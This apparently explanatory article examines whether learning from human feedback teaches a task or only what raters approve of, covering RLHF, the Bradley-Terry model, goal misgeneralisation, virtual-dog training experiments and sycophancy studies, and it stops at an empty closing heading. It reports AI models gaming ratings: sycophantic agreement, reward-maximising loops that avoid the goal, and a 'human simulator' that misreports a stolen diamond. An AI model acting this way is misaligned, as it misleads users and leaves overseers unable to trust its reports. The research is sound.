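# Does learning from human feedback teach the task or only what raters approve of?

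## What an agent can learn from being rated

Evaluative feedback is a person's judgement of how good a behaviour was. It can be a score, praise or punishment, or a choice between two outputs. Researchers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and language models, chiefly because people can often recognise good work they could not produce or specify. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare the rater to a sports coach, who cannot match the athlete's skill but whose comments still help.

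The rater is the person who judges the behaviour of the system being trained. Papers on robots and games usually say trainer or teacher, and papers on language models say annotator or labeller. The system's policy is its way of choosing actions or words in each situation, and training shifts it towards behaviour that earns high ratings. But a rating carries little information. Someone who clicks on the better of two summaries may have noticed that it was accurate, or only that it was long, and the click is the same in both cases, so high ratings alone don't show what the policy has learned.

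### Turning ratings into a reward

Some methods use the ratings almost directly. In TAMER, a 2009 method that Zhang and colleagues describe, the agent fits a function to all the feedback so far and, in each new state, takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. People often use ratings to signal whether the agent is on the right course rather than to reward its last step, so TAMER treats them as judgments of an action's long-run value. The algorithm has no representation of the task other than this prediction of approval.

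Large neural networks need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could rate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addressed this with a reward model, which is trained to predict ratings and whose predictions serve as the reward in further training. The policy acted and learned to earn more predicted reward while raters compared pairs of video clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and the reward model learned to fit their comparisons. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback was enough for most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks, and about an hour was enough for new behaviours such as a backflip.

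Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy to score well on a reward model fitted to human ratings. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard recipe for language models. Developers first fine-tune the model on example answers, so that it replies to questions instead of continuing the text. They then collect comparisons between replies and fit a reward model to those comparisons. Finally, the language model generates new replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Current chatbots also go through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so human ratings account for only part of what they do.

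Raters supply choices and reinforcement learning needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. Give output A the score *a* and output B the score *b*. The probability that a rater prefers A is then

P(A over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If A scores 3 and B scores 0, the formula gives a 95% chance that the rater prefers A. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 0 gives 50%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 13 and 10 also give 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the chosen output. The 2017 system also assumed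 that raters answer at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

### Four lessons in the same ratings

Suppose a model learns to summarise news articles from raters who like accurate summaries and also happen to like long ones. In this invented example, a summary is worth two points to raters if they believe it is accurate, and one more if it is long. Accuracy and length go together in the training data, because every pair compares a long, accurate summary with a short one that has an obvious mistake. The long, accurate summary is worth three points more, so 95% of raters choose it.

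A learner could fit those choices in four different ways. It could store a list of approved outputs, giving three points to each summary that most raters chose and none to the others. It could learn an approval cue, a feature that raises ratings without being part of the task, and give three points for length and none for accuracy. It could learn the task structure, meaning whatever makes an outcome right even when circumstances change, and give three points for accuracy and none for length. Or it could model the rater, giving two points for apparent accuracy and one for length. On every training pair, all four produce a gap of 3 points, predict a 95% chance that a rater chooses the higher-scoring summary, and incur the same loss.

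More ratings of the same sort hardly help. New pairs from the same pool show that the list fails, because it has no entry for them, but no number of such pairs will distinguish the other three learners. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) make the general point in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two settings of a network's parameters can both do well on the training data and differ elsewhere. Which one training finds depends on the learning method's built-in biases and on chance factors such as the random starting weights.

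To tell the learners apart, an experimenter has to separate features that occurred together in training. A transfer test changes the circumstances so that knowing the task and following a cue lead to different behaviour. It could use one-paragraph notices, for which a single sentence is a complete summary and the longer candidate contains invented detail that raters easily spot. An altered-feature test changes one feature and holds the rest fixed, such as by comparing an accurate summary with a padded version that repeats the same facts. To cover the case of the mistaken rater, suppose a technical article has a short, correct summary and a long one whose error the raters cannot detect. The raters judge both accurate, and 73% of them choose the long one.

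| What the learner took from the ratings | Transfer test: probability of choosing the short, accurate summary | Altered-feature test: probability of choosing the padded version | Mistaken rater: probability of choosing the correct summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of approved outputs | 50% (no entry) | 50% (no entry) | 50% (no entry) |
| An approval cue (length) | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| The task structure (accuracy) | 95% | 50% | 95% |
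| A model of the rater | 73% | 73% | 27% |

The learner that models the rater is hard to classify because it behaves well except where the rater errs. It passes the transfer test, since raters mark down inventions they can detect. A policy that always outputs the top-scoring summary would raise that 73% to 100%, and its behaviour would then match that of the learner with the task structure. In the altered-feature test, however, it behaves like the cue follower, so a preference for padding does not prove that a learner ignores accuracy.

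*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a thought experiment in which an AI system operates a vault that protects a diamond, and a second model, the reporter, answers questions about what is happening in the vault. People label the training examples by watching the predicted camera footage. The reporter could be a "direct translator", which bases its answers on the system's internal representation of the vault, or a "human simulator", which works out what a person would conclude from the footage. As long as the people are right, both give the same answers and have the same loss. If a thief swaps the diamond and doctors the camera, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

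Any labelling mistake in the training data breaks the tie in favour of the human simulator, which reproduces the mistake. Suppose some of the summariser's training pairs are of the technical kind, where 73% of raters choose the wrong summary. On those pairs, the learner that scores summaries on accuracy alone has an average loss of about 2.24, against 0.58 for the learner that models the rater, so training favours the rater model even though the other learner is the better summariser.

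Loss is not the only influence on what an agent learns, however. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* grants that when the reward is flawed, the motivation the developers intended is not the best-scoring one, but it describes several other influences, including what pretraining has made likely and how simple or fast a given way of computing the answer is. It notes that many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without ever exploiting loopholes that would have increased their reward, because they never stumbled on them. A detailed model of raters' blind spots may likewise increase reward in principle but be hard to learn. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains why an agent's motivation matters even while behaviour in training is the same. A system that pursues reward as such has an incentive to find new routes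 to it when they open up, whereas a collection of habits tuned to the training situations is unlikely to pursue unprecedented strategies competently.

### Misreading the ratings and misreading the reward

RLHF trains a reward model and a policy, and either can learn the wrong thing. The reward model may learn to score length when the raters were responding to accuracy. Even if the reward model is right, the policy may learn the wrong behaviour from it. Suppose the reward model scores only accuracy, and the policy has been trained only on long articles, whose accurate summaries run to three paragraphs. The policy may learn to write three paragraphs about everything. Given a one-line notice, it would then invent details to fill the space, even though the reward model would give that summary a lower score.

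A standard example of policy error is a video game in which the agent is rewarded if and only if it collects a coin. During training the coin sits at the end of the level. The reward is correct, but the agent learns to go to the end of the level instead of learning to collect the coin (*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, 2025). *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) emphasises that the agent's skill at getting through levels carries over to new ones while its goal does not. Shah and colleagues include this combination of retained skill and wrong goal in their definition of goal misgeneralisation. A system that simply fails in a new setting does not qualify, because it is not competently pursuing any goal.

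When the reward model is available, a fairly direct way to tell the two errors apart is to have it score the bad behaviour and good behaviour in the same situation. If the bad behaviour scores higher, the fault lies in the reward model, as it did for the simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022). If the good behaviour scores higher, the policy has failed to follow a sound reward. Correcting the reward model calls for comparisons that separate the cue from the task, while correcting the policy calls for training in more varied situations. Rater mistakes are a separate problem, because a reward model that fits the ratings perfectly and a policy that follows the reward perfectly will still reproduce them.

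Without the reward model, an agent's behaviour may not be enough to show whether the fault lies in the ratings or the policy. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained with RLHF in 2022 to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when asked about stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues first suspected a policy error, because training had probably consisted mostly of innocent questions, on which "be informative" and "be informative unless it does harm" lead to the same answers. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they may well have preferred answers like the one about stealing, in which case the policy learned exactly what the ratings rewarded. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings on harmful questions had been noisy, and the cause remains undecided. Rating and policy errors can also occur together.

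### Teaching a concept and selecting one

An agent that starts from random weights has to learn everything from its training. A language model has been trained on an enormous amount of text before RLHF begins, so it may already have usable concepts of accuracy, length and what readers tend to like. Ratings could then select one of these concepts rather than teach a new one.

The mathematics of RLHF makes the selecting explicit. Developers usually train the policy to maximise reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model, with a constant β that sets the strength of the penalty. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, and Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, both start from the known solution to this problem. In the notation of Li and Liu it reads

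new probability of a reply ∝ original probability × e^(reward / β)

Suppose the original model writes a certain kind of summary 1% of the time, and that this kind scores 3 points higher than the alternative. With β at 0.5, its odds rise by a factor of e^6, or about 400, so it now appears 80% of the time and looks like a new skill. But if the original probability was one in a billion, the same reward raises it only to about one in 2.5 million, and the model will still almost never produce such a summary. The formula describes an optimum that real training only approximates, but it shows why a large change in behaviour is poor evidence that ratings taught anything. Li and Liu propose asking instead what the original model can produce within a realistic number of attempts. By this test, training has selected a behaviour if the original model already produces it when sampled many times, and has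 created a capability if it makes reachable a behaviour that would otherwise need a long chain of improbable steps.

There is some evidence that selection requires little information. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured the length of the shortest program they could find that gets a pretrained model to a given level of performance on mathematics problems, translation or instruction following. For some of these tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. That is about the size of one photograph, and leaves very little room to store a new concept. However, models that had only been pretrained often needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best performance. Further training cut this by several orders of magnitude, so the later stages clearly make existing ability much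 easier to reach. The measurements also concern adaptation in general, not human ratings in particular.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, applies the idea to character. It proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. Lambert is sympathetic to the selecting view but thinks it holds mainly for light training. Developers now use much more computation for reinforcement learning than they did, and a base model trained this way on mathematics problems can learn to write out long chains of reasoning and then improve on many other reasoning tests. But most of that growth comes from training on problems with checkable answers, so it is weaker evidence against the selecting view of human ratings.

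If ratings mostly select among concepts a model already has, the four lessons are different in kind. The summariser does not have to work out what accuracy is from a few thousand clicks, which would be difficult. It needs only enough evidence to favour accuracy over its other concepts, which include length and, very likely, a fair idea of what pleases a reader.

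## How people give ratings and what they mean by them

The raters in the summariser example had fixed tastes, and the learner only had to infer them. People who train an agent also have a purpose, and they choose their praise and criticism with some expectation of how the agent will interpret it. If the agent interprets the feedback differently, it can learn the wrong behaviour even when the ratings were sensible.

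### Reward as reinforcement and as communication

A parent who gives a two-year-old candy for using the toilet might expect the child to think that using the toilet is a good way to get candy, or that it must be correct because it earned candy. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) call the first use of feedback "reinforcement" and the second "communication". They designed a task to find out which one people have in mind.

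Each hypothesis has a learner to match. A reward-maximising learner adds up the feedback it expects for an action and for everything that follows:

value of an action = f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + …

Here f₀ is the feedback on the action itself, f₁ is the feedback on the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later feedback counts. An action-signalling learner instead uses feedback as evidence about the policy the teacher wants. It starts with a probability for each possible target policy and updates it by Bayes' rule:

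P(policy | feedback) ∝ P(policy) × P(feedback | policy)

Praise for turning right at some spot makes every policy that turns right there more probable. Once the learner has worked out which way to turn, more praise gives it no new information, so it has no reason to return there to be praised again.

When the task is to press a lever once, both learners end up doing the same thing. They can behave differently when a task has several steps and the learner can repeat the ones that earn praise. In the task Ho and colleagues used, a virtual dog has to walk to a house without entering the garden. The map is a square of nine tiles, with the dog at the bottom left, the house at the top right and the garden on the four tiles at the bottom right. The correct route is up, up, right, right.

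Suppose the owner praises each correct step (+0.5), gives a treat when the dog enters the house (+1) and scolds each wrong step (−0.5). The direct route earns three praises and a treat, or 2.5 points. But the dog could also turn off just before the house and walk back through the garden:

| Step | Feedback | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Up the path | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Up the path | +0.5 | 1.0 |
| Right along the path | +0.5 | 1.5 |
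| Down into the garden | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Down, still in the garden | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Left, out of the garden and back to the start | +0.5 | 1.0 |

Each lap brings the dog back to where it began with one more point. One lap followed by the direct route earns 3.5 points, a second lap raises that to 4.5, and a dog that doesn't discount later rewards does best by never going in. This is a positive reward cycle, a loop of behaviour that returns to its start with net positive reward. The action-signalling learner avoids this problem because the same feedback correctly marks every step as right or wrong.

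An owner who expected the dog to maximise reward could easily remove the cycle by saving all praise for the house, or by replacing each scolding with a shock worth −1 so that a lap earns nothing. People who leave such cycles in their feedback probably don't think of it as a quantity for the learner to maximise.

### What people did with the virtual dogs

In the first experiment, 39 people rated 24 single steps by 24 different dogs, covering every possible move on the map. They used a slider that ran from a mild shock through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats. People might have thought a scolding hurt far more than praise pleased, in which case the laps would not leave a dog better off, so Ho and colleagues asked what the dogs would prefer. Of the 39 people, 35 thought a dog would rather have two scoldings and four praises than nothing. By this kind of reckoning, 36 of the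 39 had created at least one positive reward cycle. The six-step lap earned 1.20 points on average.

A second version, with 80 people, tested whether the mixture of physical and verbal feedback had caused the result. Half the participants could give only shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits, and the other half could give only scolding and praise. Cycles were created by 36 of the 40 people in the physical group and 35 of the 40 in the verbal group.

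The feedback of 15 people fitted the pattern of signalling correct actions, but another 16 praised almost any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house. Most of these 16 had mentioned the house when asked to describe the task, so they had understood it. They may have meant to teach the dog to stay on the path first and reach the house later. In their earlier report of the experiment, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues found only one participant whose feedback would have suited a reward-maximising learner.

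Feedback on isolated steps leaves out the history of teaching, so the second set of experiments used a single dog that improved over several days. The participants believed they were training the dog, but its behaviour was scripted. After two perfect days, the dog walked the six-step lap, and the 37 participants gave it 0.67 points on average. In a longer version with 41 participants, the dog performed perfectly for seven days before walking the lap, and the average fell to 0.19, which was not reliably different from zero. People slowly reduce their praise as a learner succeeds, but they were still praising the intermediate steps at the end.

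The third set of experiments gave people a chance to notice the problem and correct it. In each of three experiments, 180 participants trained learners that responded to their feedback. Four of the six learning algorithms maximised reward and two were action-signalling. The dogs sometimes acted at random in one experiment and never did in another. In the third, the learner was a virtual child who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

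People taught all the learners to stay on the path, but they were much more successful at teaching the action-signalling learners to reach the end of it. The reward-maximising learners tended to walk around collecting praise. Participants did not respond by praising intermediate steps less. In the first of these experiments, they praised those steps slightly more when teaching the algorithms that planned ahead, which were the hardest to teach. All six algorithms were capable of learning the task, because a simulated teacher that rewarded only entering the house and punished mistakes could train them.

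These results come from online workers and one small map. The two uses of feedback can also overlap, since praise would hardly work as a sign of correctness if it were not also pleasant. Still, people kept to a communicative strategy even when it was visibly failing. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Social is special* that the strategy makes sense with human learners. In their example, a mentor praises a student, Allen, for writing short, clear sentences. Allen keeps writing them after the mentor has stopped reading his work, whereas a pure reward-maximiser would have no reason to continue.

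A learner that interprets feedback as communication may still not learn the structure of the task. The algorithm that people taught most easily treated the correct move on each tile as a separate fact. It learned what the teacher wanted done on this map, and would have had no basis for choosing moves if the house had been somewhere else.

### Why a far-sighted agent avoids the goal

Knox and Stone had found the same problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), while studying how far ahead an agent trained by people should look. Earlier systems had all discounted future feedback unusually heavily, and they suspected that this was because people give so much praise. In two earlier studies, 45 of 46 trainers had given more positive than negative reward in total, including some whose agents played Tetris very badly.

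When feedback is mostly positive, some loop is likely to give a net positive reward. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent stops receiving that reward. A loop that gives an average reward of 0.5 per step is worth 0.5 / (1 − γ) to an agent that stays in it forever. This is 0.5 when γ is 0, about 1.7 when γ is 0.7, and 50 when γ is 0.99. So when γ is 0.99, an agent next to the goal should enter it only if the trainer's reward for doing so is more than about 50. When γ is 1, the loop has unlimited value and no finite reward is enough.

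Knox and Stone first tested this with reward models from 19 people who had trained a simulated car to climb out of a valley. They kept each reward model fixed and varied the discount factor, γ. When γ was 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and at 0.99, 18 of them did. Raising γ from 0 to 1 made the agent worse at the task, even though it earned more predicted human reward with every model.

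Those people had trained agents that looked only at immediate reward, and they might have taught a far-sighted one differently. In a second experiment, people trained an agent with one of five discount factors (γ) to cross a 30-tile maze. Success fell as γ rose. The groups had only seven to ten members, but the difference between the lowest and highest γ was clear (p = 0.0006). Trainers of far-sighted agents adapted somewhat by giving more punishment, but this was usually not enough. Of the 42 reward models, 35 (83.3%) contained at least one positive reward cycle. *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2013) later gave this share as 66.7%, but in the original study that was the proportion of trainers whose rewards were mostly positive.

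Setting γ to 0, as TAMER does, removes the agent's incentive to avoid the goal in order to keep collecting reward. But its reward model can then represent only a policy, not a more general goal. In their 2013 paper, Knox and Stone tried sending the agent back to the start whenever it reached the goal, so that reaching it no longer ended the reward. Agents with γ at 0.99 could then learn the maze, and they coped better when the maze was later changed.

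### Feedback about the past and the future

Both learners in the dog experiments assume that feedback concerns the step the agent has just taken. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) reports that people do not always use feedback this way. The researchers asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. Participants could send positive or negative messages, which the instructions described as feedback, about the whole kitchen or a particular object.

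Fifteen of the 18 participants rewarded an empty bowl or baking tray while it was still on the shelf. Since an empty bowl on a shelf is not progress on the task, they must have been suggesting what Sophie should pick up next. But the algorithm credited the reward to whatever she had just done. Most participants also gave more positive than negative feedback from the beginning, before Sophie was doing much right, and 69.8% of all rewards were positive. Some said in interviews that they thought she would learn better that way. All but one managed to teach her the task, so this degree of misunderstanding slows learning but does not necessarily prevent it.

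Feedback also depends on what the learner has done before. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) told each participant that a virtual dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at reaching a goal without crossing green tiles. The bad dog walked straight through the green, the alright dog took a detour round it, and the good dog took the shortest permitted route. After two rounds of its usual behaviour, every dog took the detour. Participants rated the first step of that detour on a scale from −50 to 50, giving an average of 9.8 to the bad dog, −18.3 to the alright dog and −10.8 to the good dog.

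MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people rate something close to an action's advantage, which is how much better it is than what the agent normally does. Suppose the shortest route is worth 10, the detour 6 and trampling the green 2. The detour then has an advantage of +4 for a bad dog, which usually tramples the green, and −4 for a good dog, which usually takes the shortest route. If people rate this way, the alright dog should have received about 0 for taking its usual detour, but it received the lowest average of the three. Perhaps people were also punishing it for failing to improve. In any case, a learner that treats feedback as a fixed property of each action will get contradictory ratings for the same step. MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm, COACH, that allows for feedback changing as the agent improves, and used it to teach a physical robot five behaviours.

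Asking people to compare two outputs avoids some of these difficulties. The rater judges each output against a specific alternative and has no next step to encourage. But comparisons don't help when raters prefer the wrong output.

### What raters of language models prefer

The best-known study of such preferences is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). Sycophancy means endorsing a user's stated or implied view even when it is wrong. The study found it in five chatbots of the time, all trained partly on human feedback. When users suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When users questioned Claude 1.3's answers, it wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions.

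To see whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model in which the gap in scores between replies A and B is a weighted sum of these features:

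gap = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃

Each φ is +1 if reply A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight raters give the feature. The model predicted 71.3% of choices in new pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response raters preferred, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also predicted higher ratings. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, so these raters were not choosing flattery above all else. The analysis is correlational and relies on GPT-4's labels, so raters may have been responding to some other quality that accompanied agreement and that GPT-4 was not asked about.

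Sharma and colleagues also tested reward models, which Anthropic calls preference models. Both people and reward models usually, but not reliably, preferred a reply that corrected the user's mistake to a well-written one that confirmed it. When the researchers used the reward model for Claude 2 to select replies or train a language model, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also used this reward model to pick the best of many replies, and the replies it picked were more truthful when they added a request for truthful answers to the conversation. It seems the reward model could distinguish truthful replies from untruthful ones better than its ordinary scores suggested.

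Raters may knowingly favor a wrong reply because it agrees with them, but they can also be mistaken about what is true. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found signs of bias even when annotators marked specific kinds of error instead of giving an overall preference. It suggested that this happens because people are more likely to take a confident statement as fact, and because complex language may make the writer seem knowledgeable and the content therefore true. If so, telling raters to judge only accuracy would not remove the influence of tone, because tone affects what they believe is accurate.

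Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right is a good answer. They used a language model to grade how far replies in three datasets endorsed the user's claims, and whether those claims were valid. The grader matched the majority of human judges on 92% of the 299 examples checked. The table shows how much more often the more agreeable reply was preferred than the less agreeable one.

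| Dataset and raters | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers playing the user) | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (real users voting on replies) | +8.6 points | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 points | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Raters preferred agreement only weakly overall, and a tie was the most common result in all three datasets. Much of this preference appears where agreement is appropriate. But visitors to Chatbot Arena strongly favoured replies that endorsed bad moral and interpersonal claims, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured replies that did not. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions and the choice of raters explain some of this difference. That is plausible, but the datasets also contain different conversations and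 replies, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

The HH-RLHF results are compatible with those of Sharma and colleagues, who found a modest preference for agreement in the same data, but the results make it harder to attribute sycophancy to a general human preference for flattery. However, even ratings that reward agreement for good reasons can mislead a learner. If most users in a dataset are right, agreement is correlated with correctness, just as length was with accuracy in the summariser's training pairs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that such data could teach a broad association between agreement and reward.

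### Misread ratings and mistaken ratings

An agent that learns from people can fail because the feedback is poor or because it misinterprets the feedback. The feedback that kept the reward-maximising dogs out of the house was good enough to teach the action-signalling dogs. The reward-maximising dogs failed because they treated a comment on each step as a reward to accumulate. A learner with a better model of what people mean by praise could have succeeded without better ratings.

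That remedy does not work for the Chatbot Arena votes on bad moral claims, because these users really did prefer responses that validated the claims. A learner needs another source of information to learn that the claims deserved correction, such as raters with different instructions or an independent check on the answer.

In language models the two problems can also combine. Suppose agreement raises a reply's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, about the largest effect that Sharma and colleagues found for any feature. This is a gap of only 0.24 in the Bradley-Terry score, a small effect on raters' choices. But a policy trained to maximise the score, with the penalty constant β at 0.1, would multiply the odds of an agreeing reply by e^2.4, or about 11. Shapira and colleagues prove the general conditions under which training amplifies this kind of bias.

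## What ratings can and cannot pin down in theory

Raters' choices may not determine what they value, even if the raters make no mistakes and the learner interprets their choices correctly. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine it. The reward behind a set of comparisons often isn't identifiable, because many reward functions fit the comparisons equally well and differ only on pairs nobody compared.

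### Rewards that fit the same comparisons

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough to store toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the rater prefers the large red one. Suppose a box's reward is one weight for being large plus another for being red, and raters choose the large red box 95% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, that requires a score gap of about 3, so the two weights must add up to about 3, but the data don't determine how much each contributes.

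| Weight for large | Weight for red | Training pair: chance of choosing large red over small blue | New pair: chance of choosing large blue over small red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −2 | 95% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 95% | 50% |
| 0 | 3 | 95% | 5% |

As with the summaries, more comparisons of the same kind would not determine the weights, so the result depends on the training method. Gradient descent, the standard method, repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. Here it would always change both weights by the same amount, so a model that starts with both at zero ends with both at 1.5 and scores the two boxes in the new pair equally. Tien and colleagues use the term "reward misidentification" for a learned reward that has low test error but leads to poor behaviour once a policy optimises it.

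Features rarely coincide perfectly in real data. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats the problem as causal inference and sets out conditions under which comparisons identify differences in reward. One condition is that every combination of the relevant features has some chance of appearing. Features that are strongly but imperfectly correlated meet this condition, so in principle enough data would separate them, but the amount needed may be very large.

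An experiment with UltraFeedback, a dataset of replies scored for truthfulness and instruction-following, illustrates this. Preferences were generated by a known formula that weighted truthfulness at 1/4 and instruction-following at 3/4. When the two features were uncorrelated in training, the reward model was right on 64.5% of new pairs in which they were negatively correlated. When the training correlation was 0.9, this fell to 57.8%. Accuracy on pairs like those in training barely changed, from 69.3% to 67.6%. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so it is ordinary for these features to be correlated.

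Another condition is that no hidden factor influences both the replies people see and the ones they prefer. This can fail when people rate answers to their own questions. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask about niche topics, get replies full of jargon, and like them. Their ratings don't show whether a layperson with the same question would want the jargon.

### When the ambiguity matters

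Some ambiguity in the reward is harmless. For example, adding 10 to every score changes neither the choices nor the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats ambiguity in general as a problem only if two rewards that fit the same data give different results in the intended use.

For an agent that acts over many steps, one harmless change is potential shaping. Choose any number Φ for each state, and add the following to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

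γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a complete route, shaping adds each state's discounted Φ on arrival and subtracts it on departure, so only the starting state's Φ remains. If all starting states have the same Φ, every complete route gains or loses the same amount. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of complete routes determine the reward except for this kind of shaping and the rewards for transitions the agent can never reach. If raters can also compare fragments of any length, only the rewards for impossible transitions remain undetermined.

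This is a surprisingly strong positive result, but it holds only if raters make errors exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Under that model, the error rate shows how much better one route is than another. If 95% of raters choose one route over another, the difference in value is larger than if 73% do. Raters who never made mistakes would reveal only the order of the routes, which is not always enough to choose well when an action's outcome is uncertain.

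The result also assumes that the agent stays in one environment. A transition that was impossible in training may be possible elsewhere, and the ratings do not constrain its reward. The problem is worse if feedback reflects only an action's expected value, as it would if people rate something like the advantage that MacGlashan and colleagues proposed. Suppose an action leads to one of two rooms with equal probability. A reward of 2 for each room has the same average as rewards of 10 and −6, so this feedback cannot distinguish the two hypotheses. In another environment, where the action always leads to the second room, its reward is 2 under one hypothesis and −6 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward that fits such feedback perfectly can give an action any value wherever the two environments' transition probabilities differ. The theorem applies only when reward can depend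 on where an action leads.

### Feedback that separates the cue from the task

If one environment doesn't determine the reward, a teacher can use several. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) study how to choose them in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. They treat reward as a weighted sum of known features, and each piece of feedback rules out the weights that conflict with it. An environment allows only comparisons between things that can happen in it. They prove that if a second environment allows a feature difference that no combination of differences from the first can reproduce, then some wrong reward fits all possible feedback from the first environment but not from both. In the robot example, the first room only allows a comparison between a large red box and a small blue one. Adding a second room with a large blue box and a small red one would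 determine the weights.

Their algorithm first picks environments that together allow as many different constraints as possible, then picks informative feedback within them. They tested it in small grid worlds, some containing lava, and held out 10 of 50 layouts. The learned rewards led to perfect behaviour in the held-out plain grids and nearly perfect behaviour in the lava grids. The same amount of feedback chosen at random did worse throughout, even though it covered more environments (for demonstrations in the lava grids, an average of 7.1 environments against 5.5). Random pairs of routes in the lava grids rarely differed in whether they touched lava, so comparing them taught the learner little about lava, the feature that mattered most. The teacher was a program that knew the true reward. A human teacher would have to suspect that colour was a cue before thinking to bring in a large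 blue box.

Developers of language models can make a similar change to the pairs they use. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analyse direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. They find that the policy can pick up a cue in two ways: preferred replies may have more of the cue on average, or the cue may be correlated with the features that matter. Both depend on where the pairs come from, so more pairs from the same source won't help. Their remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good replies that differ in the cue, and to assign the winner at random. In the robot example, a tie would be a large red box against a large blue one. Only a colour weight of 0 fits a 50–50 split, which leaves a weight of 3 for size.

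*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) shows that a tie between two replies has no effect if the model already gives them the same score. The paper also reports that choosing the ties the model is most wrong about reduces its reliance on cues by a similar amount with fewer ties.

Ties are less effective when raters like the cue. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) notes that random labels limit the model's use of the cue but leave the bias in the original pairs. If raters prefer red boxes, the original pairs raise the colour weight while the ties lower it. Someone also has to decide which replies are equally good. A commenter on the post *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better* imagines raters who can judge only how good an answer looks after careful study. Ties would then make a model rely less on what looks good at a glance, but they could not take it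 beyond the raters' careful judgement.

Raters can also provide more information than a choice between two outputs. Hwang and colleagues add the rater's reason, such as "because it picks up the large box", and train the reward model to explain the preference through features related to that reason. This made the reward model up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives when cues changed. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that having people pick the best of three outputs, unlike the better of two, can reveal how the values they place on different outputs vary together.

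### How training amplifies agreement

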